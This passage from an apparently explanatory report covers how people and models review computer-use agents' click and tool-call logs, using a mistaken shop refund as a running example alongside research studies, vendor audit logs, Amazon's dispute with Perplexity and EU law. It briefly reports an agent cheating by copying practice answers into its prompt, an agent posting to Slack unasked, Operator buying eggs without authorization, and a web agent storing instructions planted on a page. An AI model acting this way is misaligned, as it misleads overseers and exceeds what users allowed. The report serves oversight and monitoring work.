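Zhang and colleagues argued for clicks on the grounds that a user can watch them and step in. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a similar claim on websites with dark patterns, which are interface tricks that manipulate visitors, such as a box already ticked to share personal data. They built 16 websites with one trick each and recorded Operator, an OpenAI browser agent, completing a task on each site.

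Twenty-two people each did eight of the tasks and watched recordings of Operator doing the other eight. They could pause a recording, approve by letting it continue, or disagree by skipping it. The researchers didn't tell them that the study was about dark patterns. About 11 people did each task, and about 11 watched Operator do it.

| Trick | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when watching Operator |
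|---|---|---|
| A harmful option selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| A confusingly worded option | 46% | 82% |
| Relevant information made to look unimportant | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that looked compulsory but wasn't | 40% | 25% |

Across all 16 tricks, avoidance rose for ten, stayed level for four and fell for two, according to the paper's table of results. (Its text puts the number of improvements at 14.)

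Good supervision explains only part of this improvement. In an earlier test without supervision, Operator had either avoided the trick or stopped to consult the user on every site, so people watching it could score well by letting it continue. The five sites where Operator had stopped are a better test of the participants' own judgment. On those sites, people working alone avoided the tricks 33% of the time on average, while people watching Operator avoided them 54% of the time and still fell for nearly half.

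People also noticed dark patterns less often when watching the agent than when working alone, reporting none in 66% of cases compared with 59%. When watching, they tended to look only at what the agent had selected. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." On the refund page, a worker with the same habit could see the pointer land on "Refund full order" without noticing "Refund item" just above it.

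The display made this worse by showing the agent's written plan in one panel and the live page in another. Eight participants said they switched back and forth and often missed actions while doing so. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Practitioners who studied finished human sessions at leisure worked out the goal about 80% of the time on websites, but these participants had to do it while the page kept changing.

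Participants often stopped the agent when it did something they didn't expect, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. They also almost always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked them to confirm it. Visible clicks let a person intervene, but a user who is only watching may need a prompt to look at the right thing.

### Looking something up and noticing a mistake

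A display can make a trace much easier to use without making errors easier to notice. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source interface that shows an agent's reasoning, tool calls, files and timing in separate views, and compares it with the standard dashboard for Hermes, an open-source agent. Eight people viewed two recorded sessions, one in each interface, and answered 14 or 15 questions about each session, such as which files the agent had produced and how long it had spent on each part of the work.

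Participants took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard. They answered 93% of questions correctly with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard. Both differences were statistically significant (*p* = 0.023 for time and 0.031 for accuracy), though one very low dashboard score affected the accuracy result. Participants also reported less effort and frustration with AgentGUI. Both interfaces contained the same categories of information, so the benefit probably came from the layout.

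The quiz consisted of look-up questions and included guidance on where to find the answers, but a reviewer looking for a mistake doesn't know what to look up. In one recorded session, for example, the agent broke its instructions by copying the answers from its practice questions into the prompt it was writing. It then scored 100% on those questions and 42% on the real test. The study measured how well people could answer set questions about such a session, not whether they would have spotted the cheating on their own.

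Zhao and colleagues therefore give a good reason to organize a log by type of evidence, especially when a reviewer already has a specific question. The sessions in both interfaces consisted of tool calls, so the results can't show whether calls are easier to review than clicks.

### Using models to review long sessions

A refund takes four actions, but a desktop task can take hundreds, so few people will look through every screenshot. A company can have a model read the session first, but models had trouble identifying the important decision in AgentMonBench's software projects, and they showed similar weaknesses in newer tests on computer-use sessions.

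#### Judging whether the whole task succeeded

*AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,373 examples, each combining an instruction with a recorded session, typically of 121 steps. People made the recordings in closely related pairs, following slightly different instructions. The researchers then created failures by swapping the instructions within a pair. Each failed session therefore looks like competent work but doesn't do what the instruction asked. In one, a logo should have contained a triangle, but the person drew a pentagon, then recoloured and exported the logo as requested.

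On the harder part of the benchmark, GPT-5.5 did best, using tools to choose which screenshots to inspect. Its balanced accuracy was 80.9%. This is the average of two rates, the share of valid sessions it accepted (71.8%) and the share of failed sessions it rejected (90.0%):

(71.8% + 90.0%) ÷ 2 = 80.9%

The two rates matter separately to anyone using a model to decide what to review. Suppose the shop has 1,000 refunds, 20 of them wrong, and a model performs on them as it did on this benchmark:

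| Model | Wrong refunds caught | Wrong refunds missed | Correct refunds flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, inspecting with tools | 18 | 2 | 276 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, inspecting with tools | 15 | 5 | 228 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, given the session all at once | 12 | 8 | 61 |

With GPT-5.5, a worker would check 294 refunds to find 18 mistakes. With Qwen, the worker would check only 73 but never see eight of the mistakes. Qwen's balanced accuracy was 77.6%, close to GPT-5.5's, so the shop couldn't choose between them on that figure alone. Results on actual refunds would probably be better, because the researchers measured these rates on long sessions selected for difficulty, and newer models have come out since.

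When Lù and colleagues gave Qwen the sessions without the instructions, it labeled 98.9% of them successful, whether or not they matched the instructions. A model reviewing a session needs the user's request as much as a human reviewer does.

The models were also worst at finding unwanted side effects, where the task succeeded but something else went wrong. In one session, the agent posted the user's project update to a company-wide Slack channel, which the instruction hadn't asked for. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted the session because the requested work was done. Anyone relying on such a judge should check separately for extra messages, payments and deletions.

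People produced all the sessions, and all the failures were near misses, so the results may not apply to an agent that crashes or repeats itself. Those failures are probably easier to detect.

#### Checking one action at a time

Another approach is to stop a bad action before it happens. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that receives the user's request, the history, the current screenshot and the agent's proposed action. It quickly approves obviously useful actions. For the rest, a model works out what the action does, predicts the result and compares that result with the request. Clumsy or exploratory actions count as on task if they are a genuine attempt to help.

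The researchers tested the detector on 2,264 actions that people had labelled. In its best setting, it caught 76.8% of the off-task actions, and 89.9% of its warnings were correct. It caught a smaller share of the harmful actions that came from the agent's own mistakes (74%) and of the actions that were only irrelevant (68%).

A smaller share of the detector's warnings would be correct in ordinary use than in the test, where 44% of the actions were off task. Judging by the reported figures, the detector wrongly flagged about 7% of the on-task actions. If only one action in 100 were off task, about nine warnings in ten would be false. People who see that many false alarms may start dismissing warnings.

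Ning and colleagues also varied how they described the history to the detector. It did worst with only a list of past actions, better when screenshots were added, and best when the screenshots were replaced with a short written summary of each step and its visible effect, much like the behaviour narratives described earlier. This is some of the best available evidence on what makes a click log readable, at least to a model.

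Coordinates caused some of the remaining errors. In one, a user wanted a summary slide in LibreOffice Impress, a presentation program, and the agent clicked (339, 76). The detector misidentified the target as the "Window" menu and raised a warning, but the click was on "Slide", a reasonable place to look. If the harness had looked up and recorded the control's name, the detector wouldn't have had to infer it from the coordinates.

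#### Finding the step where things went wrong

A reviewer who knows that a session failed may ask a model where it went wrong. In *CUADebug*, human annotators marked the step that caused the failure in 184 desktop sessions, and models then tried to find it. On the largest group of sessions, the best result was 29.4% for finding the exact step and 47.6% for coming within two steps of it.

An error can happen long before its effect is visible. In one session, the agent had to turn some faint slide numbers red. It clicked once, which selected the frame around a number instead of the number. Many steps later, at the end of the session, the numbers were still grey. With tools this inaccurate, a reviewer should start reading at the suggested step but be prepared to look well before it.

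#### When the verdict is wrong

A report that an agent failed can be wrong. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited 150 sessions that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Scripts had produced these verdicts by checking things like a web address, a database field or a file. The audit found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%).

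| Finding | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent failed | 122 | 81.3% |
| The agent succeeded, but the script rejected its work | 16 | 10.7% |
| The task was impossible or something outside the agent blocked it | 7 | 4.7% |
| The available evidence couldn't settle it | 5 | 3.3% |

One of the impossible tasks was to report the battery level of a virtual computer that had no battery data. In another, a search engine returned an error, and Google then showed the agent a test to prove it was human. Scripts that checked database records in workplace software made no detected mistakes in 24 sessions, while 5 of 23 verdicts on WebArena, a set of web tasks, rejected acceptable work.

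Missing evidence explains the five unsettled sessions but not the 15.3%. Dong and colleagues warn that a log without screenshots, tool responses or timestamps can make it impossible to work out what went wrong. They chose sessions that had screenshots, so the unsettled share could easily be higher in records without them.

The audit covers only failures, so it can't measure how often a script wrongly passes a run. To label the 150 sessions, two models first reviewed each one, and they disagreed about the verdict or the type of failure in 74. Two groups of people then reviewed those 74, plus 30 on which the models had agreed. For the other 46, the researchers accepted the models' shared answer.

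A person who receives an automatic failure report should open the session before blaming the agent. They should check whether the task was possible, then whether the checking script would have accepted every valid way of doing it.

### Clicks against calls: the missing experiment

No study in this report had people review the same task both from clicks and from named calls. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared displays of a browser agent's work, and Zhao and colleagues compared two displays of tool calls. Tang and colleagues compared watching an agent with doing the task. Ning and colleagues varied how clicks were described, but they gave the descriptions to a model rather than to people and did not include named calls. This report's case for named calls therefore rests on what the records contain. That is good evidence of what a reviewer *could* find, but how much more people would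 actually find is unknown.

The shop could be the setting for an experiment that measures this:

1. **Build one system with two ways in.** The refund page and `create_refund` should run the same code, so that a click and a call have identical effects.
2. **Record every task in three forms.** Use pixel-level clicks, element actions with control names, and named calls. Keep the request, the outcome and any mistake the same in all three. It is easier to script the runs than to wait for an agent to make the same mistake three times.
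3. **Test each form as a bare log and as a full record.** The full record would add the request and the result of each action, with screenshots for all three forms. Without this step, a win for clicks might really be a win for screenshots.
4. **Include mistakes that suit each form.** A wrong `scope` is easy to see in a call, while a wrong product may be easier to see on a page than in `line_item=88213`. The set should also include an unrequested email, a missing step and a result that differs from the agent's report.
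5. **Recruit people who do the work.** Each support worker should review different tasks in each form, in a varied order, without knowing how many contain mistakes.
6. **Measure more than accuracy.** Record the errors found, the correct runs rejected, the time taken and the worker's confidence. Ask which step was wrong as well, because a worker can reject a faulty run for the wrong reason.

Such a study would have to be much larger than the existing ones. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study, people found 54% of the errors, with 24 judgments of faulty runs for each interface. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 54% to 69%, researchers would need about 165 such judgments in each condition, and more in practice because judgments by the same person tend to be alike.

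A second part should vary the setting, since clicks may be easier to review live and API calls may be easier to review in a large backlog. One group would watch refunds live, one at a time. Another would have an afternoon and a search tool to find the mistakes in a thousand completed refunds.

### What to change in practice

The results give some support to the procedure for intent findings, in which the reviewer starts from the request and reads the agent's account last. For the refund, the reviewer would list the requirements (the right order, one mug, £18.50 and no other changes), then mark each one after checking the page or the ledger. Ticks based on the agent's own account are better left out of the display, or at least labelled as the agent's claims.

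The agent should list its assumptions separately, because participants praised them and used them to find errors. A support agent might record "assumed the customer wants a refund and not a replacement". The reviewer should add any assumptions the agent left out, because an agent that misunderstood the request may not identify its own assumptions.

When someone supervises an agent live, pausing the agent before a consequential action is more dependable than asking the person to keep watching. The prompt shown at the pause should include the alternatives as well as the agent's choice, as in "Refund full order, £62.00. Other option: refund item, £18.50." This would counter the habit of looking only at what the agent selected. Prompts should also be rare, because people may stop reading them if they appear at every step.

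Models are useful for deciding what a person reads first. The shop should give the models the original request and named controls, and have people check a random sample of the sessions the models accepted to learn what they miss. Dong and colleagues used two models and sent their disagreements to a person. This is a reasonable way to choose cases, though their audit didn't test whether it finds more errors than using one model.

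Several common review habits look unsafe. Reviewers who read only the final answer miss errors that leave it plausible, and those who approve a run because its steps make sense miss errors in how the agent carried out those steps. A reviewer's confidence is also a poor reason to skip a second check, at least with an interface like the one in the third study.

Companies can test a new review tool by planting a few known mistakes among ordinary sessions and counting how many the reviewers find with the old tool and with the new one. This is a better test than review speed or user satisfaction, which are easy to measure but can improve while reviewers miss as many errors as before.

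## Establishing responsibility after an error

Once someone has found the £62.00 refund, the shop has to decide what to fix and who is responsible. The mistake could have come from the worker's instruction, the agent's plan, its grounding, the page, the shop's refund code or an approval that somebody shouldn't have given. Fixing the wrong one is wasted effort. For example, rewording the instruction won't help if the agent understood it but missed the button.

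### Tracing the error to its source

A reviewer can separate these sources by comparing pairs of records, such as the agent's plan and the control under the pointer.

| Source | Evidence in a click log with screenshots | Evidence in a call log |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The worker asked for the wrong thing, or left it unclear, and the clicks follow the request | The arguments follow the same faulty request |
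| Agent's plan | The request is clear, but the stated plan differs from it, and the click follows the plan | The arguments follow a plan that misreads the request |
| Grounding | The plan names one control and the click lands on another, on an unchanged screen | The plan names one thing and an argument identifies another, such as the wrong order number |
| Interface | The target moved, had something on top of it or had a misleading label | The tool's description or a default value misled the agent |
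| Application | The agent pressed the right control, but the ledger has a different result | The arguments are right, but the ledger has a different result |
| Approval | The approver allowed a visibly wrong action, or the prompt hid the error | The same, and the reviewer can compare the prompt with the arguments |

A click log alone can't separate any of the six, because it contains only one half of each pair. With only a call log and the original request, the reviewer can at least see that the arguments don't match what the worker wanted.

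It is easiest to work backwards from the effect, since the later stages leave the firmest evidence.

1. **Confirm the effect in the application's own records.** If the ledger has £18.50, the shop has a display problem and hasn't overpaid anyone.
2. **Compare the effect with the action.** A click on "Refund item", or a call with `scope="item"`, followed by a £62.00 refund points to the application. If the call runs a wrapper, check the wrapper's own clicks too.
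3. **Compare what the model saw with what it acted on.** For a click, use the image the model received and the one from just before the click. For a call, compare the tool definition in the model's prompt with the version that ran.
4. **Compare the target with the stated plan.** Check the harness's coordinate conversion first.
5. **Compare the plan with the instruction the model had at that moment.** This may not be the instruction the worker wrote.
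6. **Read the approval.** Find out what the approver saw before deciding whether they were careless. An approval lets an error through but rarely starts it, so this finding goes alongside the source instead of replacing it.

The fifth step is easy to skip. In a long session, the harness often shortens the conversation to fit the model's limits, and a condition like "only the mug" can be lost. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which such summaries kept an average of 17% of the user's constraints. A reviewer who reads only the worker's original message would blame the agent's plan for an error that happened because the harness had removed the condition.

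Instructions can also come from sources other than the user. Shah and Kathrotia describe a web agent that read a manipulated product page, saved the instructions hidden there to its memory, and later recalled them on other websites. The log of the faulty session might contain nothing suspicious except an unexplained memory. To trace that memory, the reviewer needs a record of each memory's source and the session in which the agent saved it.

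Models can't yet reliably find the step responsible for an error. On Who&When, a benchmark of failures by groups of agents, the best of three early methods found that step in 14.2% of cases. The benchmark's logs don't record clicks, but models also struggled to find the faulty step in the desktop sessions described earlier.

### The refund, traced

The earlier finding on intent suggests a missed click, because the agent's stated reason was to refund the mug and the buttons hadn't moved. Suppose the remaining checks find nothing unusual. The ledger has one refund of £62.00, which matches the button under the pointer, so the button worked as labelled. The buttons' accessible names match their visible text, and the harness converted the coordinates correctly.

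By elimination, grounding is the most likely source of the error, though confidence is still moderate. Nobody approved the £62.00 refund, because the shop didn't require approval. This allowed the refund to go through, but it didn't cause the misplaced click.

Suppose the agent's named call ran with `scope="order"`. If the agent's reasoning was "refund only the mug", it chose the wrong argument. If its reasoning was "the customer wants the order refunded", the plan was wrong. If the agent left `scope` out and the tool filled in "order", the tool's design better explains the error. All three cases produce the same ledger entry, and a log that stores only the final arguments may make the last two look identical.

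Establishing responsibility also takes more than finding the source of an error. *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), distinguishes where a failure becomes visible from the stage that made it possible. It divides an agent's life into creation, deployment, operation and maintenance. The refund went wrong in operation, but the model's training may have left it poor at choosing between closely spaced buttons. At deployment, the shop let the agent issue whole-order refunds without a check. A later redesign may have put the buttons closer together.

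Chen and colleagues offer this as a way of organizing an investigation, not as a tested causal model, but it does guard against convenient verdicts. The shop could have prevented the loss from the refund with one permission setting, even though the label "grounding error" suggests that the model company was responsible. To discover this, the reviewer has to check the agent's permissions and the page's version history as well as the run's log.

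### Whose name is in the application's log

The shop's payment system keeps its own record of who issued each refund. An agent that clicks in a worker's logged-in browser will normally appear there under the worker's name, while an API call can use a separate credential. Here are three invented entries for the same refund:

```
Click in the worker's session
  user: j.patel        refund £62.00

Call with a shared agent credential
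  user: refund-agent   refund £62.00

Call with both identities
  user: refund-agent   on_behalf_of: j.patel
  request: msg_118     refund £62.00
```

Anyone reading the first entry would probably ask J. Patel why they refunded the whole order. The second entry shows that Patel didn't press the button, but it doesn't identify who made the request. If twenty workers use the same agent, a thousand refunds a month will all appear under the same name. Only the third entry lets a reviewer trace the refund to the message about the mug.

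Network records may not help with the first entry. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* says the office agent's built-in browser sends its traffic from the user's own machine. Websites receive what looks like ordinary traffic from that device, even if the user is directing the session from a phone. Cowork can also run scheduled tasks with nobody present, according to Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026), so an entry under Patel's name at three in the morning doesn't show that Patel was at work.

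The simplest remedy is to give a clicking agent its own login to the shop's software. The software's log then distinguishes the agent's actions from the worker's, and the shop can set a lower refund limit on the agent's account. The harness still has to record which worker made each request. If the agent must use the worker's login, the reviewer has to match the harness's click times to the ledger. If the harness has no record of the run, the worker may be unable to prove that they didn't issue the refund themselves.

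### What administrators can see

An organization that builds its own harness decides what to save, while one that buys a finished agent depends on the vendor's exports, which tend to cover tool calls better than what was on the screen.

Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announces that compliance teams at Enterprise customers can retrieve Cowork sessions through an API, in beta. Anthropic lists the content as prompts, responses, tool calls, skills and artifacts, all "captured as transcript text". Text can preserve a click's coordinates and the model's surrounding words, but not the appearance of the two refund buttons. A company that expects to investigate clicks should run a test session and check whether it can retrieve the images.

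According to Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise*, Cowork sends out events for tool calls and for files it reads or changes, and records whether each action was approved manually or automatically. A shared account identifier links these events to the session content. Without the distinction between manual and automatic approval, "approved" could mean either that a person read the prompt or that a setting let everything through.

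Anthropic's audit log still left out Cowork, according to a September update to a guide by Harmonic Security, which sells security software. An administrator who searched only that log would find no sign of the refund and might conclude that the agent hadn't run.

OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* describes exported log files that nobody can alter. They record when an agent ran, what triggered it, and its use of connectors, skills and memory. The system may deliver the same event more than once, so each event has an identifier for removing duplicates. A reviewer who doesn't remove them could count one refund as two and wrongly blame the agent for paying twice.

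OpenAI keeps the data on its compliance platform for 30 days, and customers who want to keep it longer must download it continuously. If a mistake is found in a quarterly stocktake, the log could already be gone.

Screenshots are kept on a different schedule. According to Magic Mirror Security's *ChatGPT browser assistants FAQs*, a vendor's summary of OpenAI's documentation, screenshots and action logs from ChatGPT's agent mode stay available until the user deletes the chat, and OpenAI then removes them within 90 days. On business accounts, administrators can control retention. The shop should do so, because otherwise the person whose session is under review may be able to delete the best evidence, deliberately or by accident.

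A vendor may also hold images that its customer can't easily get. In Cowork, automated safety checks can have access to the latest screenshot, and Anthropic can keep a copy in its record of the check. The shop shouldn't rely on that copy as its own backup.

### An unrequested grocery order

In February 2025, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler described asking OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, to find cheap eggs for delivery. Operator bought a dozen without his authorization, paying $31.43 including charges through Instacart, a grocery delivery service. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask for confirmation before buying anything and acknowledged that the safeguard had failed.

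The public account is enough to tell whether some of the six sources contributed to the error. Fowler asked for a search, so the instruction didn't call for an order, and Instacart's system apparently processed the agent's input correctly. No one approved the order, although the product's own rule required approval.

The published story doesn't show why Operator placed the order. Operator might have taken "find" to mean "buy", which would be an error in its plan. It might have pressed the order button while trying to see the delivery charge, which would be a grounding or interface error. Or it might have intended to buy and failed to recognise that the purchase needed confirmation. Operator's stated reasoning and the screenshots around the final click would help distinguish these explanations, but the story doesn't include a full trace.

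Whichever explanation is right, a rule like the one suggested for `refund_order` could have stopped the purchase. The harness would have held a call such as `place_order(total=31.43)` until Fowler approved it, without relying on the model to recognise a purchase. Instacart's records would probably look the same as for any other order from a customer's account.

### Amazon against Perplexity

A US court has now considered who is acting when an agent operates in a user's account. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return navigation instructions. The browser on the user's own computer sends the requests to Amazon.

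Amazon objected that it couldn't tell Perplexity's Comet agent from a customer. In the letter *Demand to Cease and Desist*, dated 31 October 2025, Kaba (2025) accused Perplexity on Amazon's behalf of having "persistently refused to operate transparently". Amazon wanted Comet to stop presenting itself as Google's Chrome browser. According to Search Engine Journal's summary, Perplexity replied that the agent acts for the user and inherits the user's permissions.

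The technical dispute was over a user-agent string, a line of text that identifies the visiting program to a website. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. The string would also have separated the assistant's actions from the customer's in Amazon's logs, but the risk of being blocked gave Perplexity a good commercial reason not to send it.

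Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its AI shopping assistant out of Amazon accounts. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order about a week later (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

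On 4 August, the appeals court set the order aside. The anti-hacking law applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. The judges read "whoever" as a person and considered the assistant a tool. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but its servers didn't contact Amazon's, so on this record the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers.

The Ninth Circuit's decision to lift restrictions on AI agents accessing Amazon doesn't make users liable for everything their agents do. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges: "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the actions of its assistant, Comet, under other laws, including tort law, which covers compensation for wrongful harm. The ruling therefore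 doesn't decide who would pay if Comet bought the wrong television. Amazon can also still restrict agents through its terms of service. In a comment on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asked whether Amazon might now pursue the users.

The decision also depended on where the software ran. An agent running on its provider's virtual computer would contact Amazon directly, and the court left open whether a provider's control over an agent could ever count as access. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, argues that the machine's location is a poor test because agents are increasingly moving to providers' servers. Wu would instead ask whom the agent was acting for, and a provider would share the user's authorization unless it had used the session for its own purposes.

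Wu's test compares the agent's action with the user's request, as a reviewer does. But the website's operator never sees that request. Wu acknowledges this and replies that the operator can examine the traffic reaching its servers and get the rest through discovery, the exchange of evidence before a trial. If the provider's log contains only screen coordinates, discovery won't show much about what the user asked for. The same record would have to contain both the user's instruction and the steps taken to carry it out.

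In its latest ruling, on 10 September, the Ninth Circuit rejected a further request from Amazon and left the court's August decision in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case continues in the district court. On 21 September, Constantin reported that Amazon had filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law than on hacking law (*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Amazon now alleges that Perplexity told the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The dispute may therefore depend on server records that neither the user nor a reviewer of the clicks would have seen.

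Amazon has also blocked Muse, an assistant from Meta, complaining that it doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods.

### What EU law requires of the record

Two EU laws affect what an agent's developer must keep and show. The AI Act requires logging for certain systems, and the new Product Liability Directive governs compensation claims for harm.

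#### The AI Act

The logging duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used to recruit people or assess their credit. The refund agent probably doesn't count as high-risk, but an agent that opened job applications in a browser and clicked "Reject" very likely would.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring once the system is in use, and to the deployer's monitoring of its operation. The provider is the company that develops the system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name. The deployer is the organization that uses it.

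Under Article 19, providers must keep the automatically generated logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law says otherwise. Article 26 requires the same of deployers. A recruiter that left its only copy on a platform with 30-day retention would risk breaching the six-month minimum. The text doesn't specify whether a customer "controls" a log that it could have downloaded but didn't.

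These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment. For AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, the date is 2 August 2028.

#### The Product Liability Directive

Directive 2024/2853 applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and counts software as a product. It lets individuals claim for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data that they don't use professionally. The shop couldn't use it to recover the £43.50, because the shop is a business and its loss is purely financial. A person whose agent clicked the wrong folder and permanently deleted the family photographs might have a claim.

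Under Article 9, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal if the claimant has presented enough to make the claim plausible. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily accessible and understandable way. According to the directive's recitals, this can include new documents that the defendant compiles from existing evidence. A developer with coordinates, accessibility trees and screenshots might therefore have to combine them into a list of named steps.

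Article 10 gives courts grounds to presume that a product was defective, including the defendant's failure to disclose the evidence and an obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable use. A court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

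#### Would bare coordinates be enough?

| Rule | Would a log of bare coordinates serve its purpose? | Where the text is silent |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Probably not. It records events, but a click at (912, 540) doesn't show whether the agent rejected an applicant or opened a file | What each event must contain, outside a special rule for remote biometric identification |
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | It could meet the six-month minimum and still be useless after six months | Whether screenshots and accessibility trees are part of the "logs" |
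| Directive, Article 9 | Poorly. The developer can disclose it, but can't turn it into an understandable account without the screens | Whether a developer should have recorded more in the first place |
| Directive, Article 10 | It gives the claimant little direct proof and the developer little with which to rebut a presumption | Whether a thin log counts as a failure to disclose |

Neither law specifies an action space, so whether an agent uses named calls or clicks doesn't by itself determine compliance. A log of calls without their arguments would have much the same weakness as a log of click coordinates. The table's reading of Article 12 is based on the article's stated purposes, but a court could interpret "recording of events" more narrowly.

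The directive may do more than the AI Act to make developers keep good records, even though it contains no general duty to log. In the case of the deleted photographs, if the user had asked the agent to delete that folder, the saved instruction and a screenshot of the click could defeat the claim. A developer that had kept only the click's coordinates would have little evidence to rebut a presumed defect.
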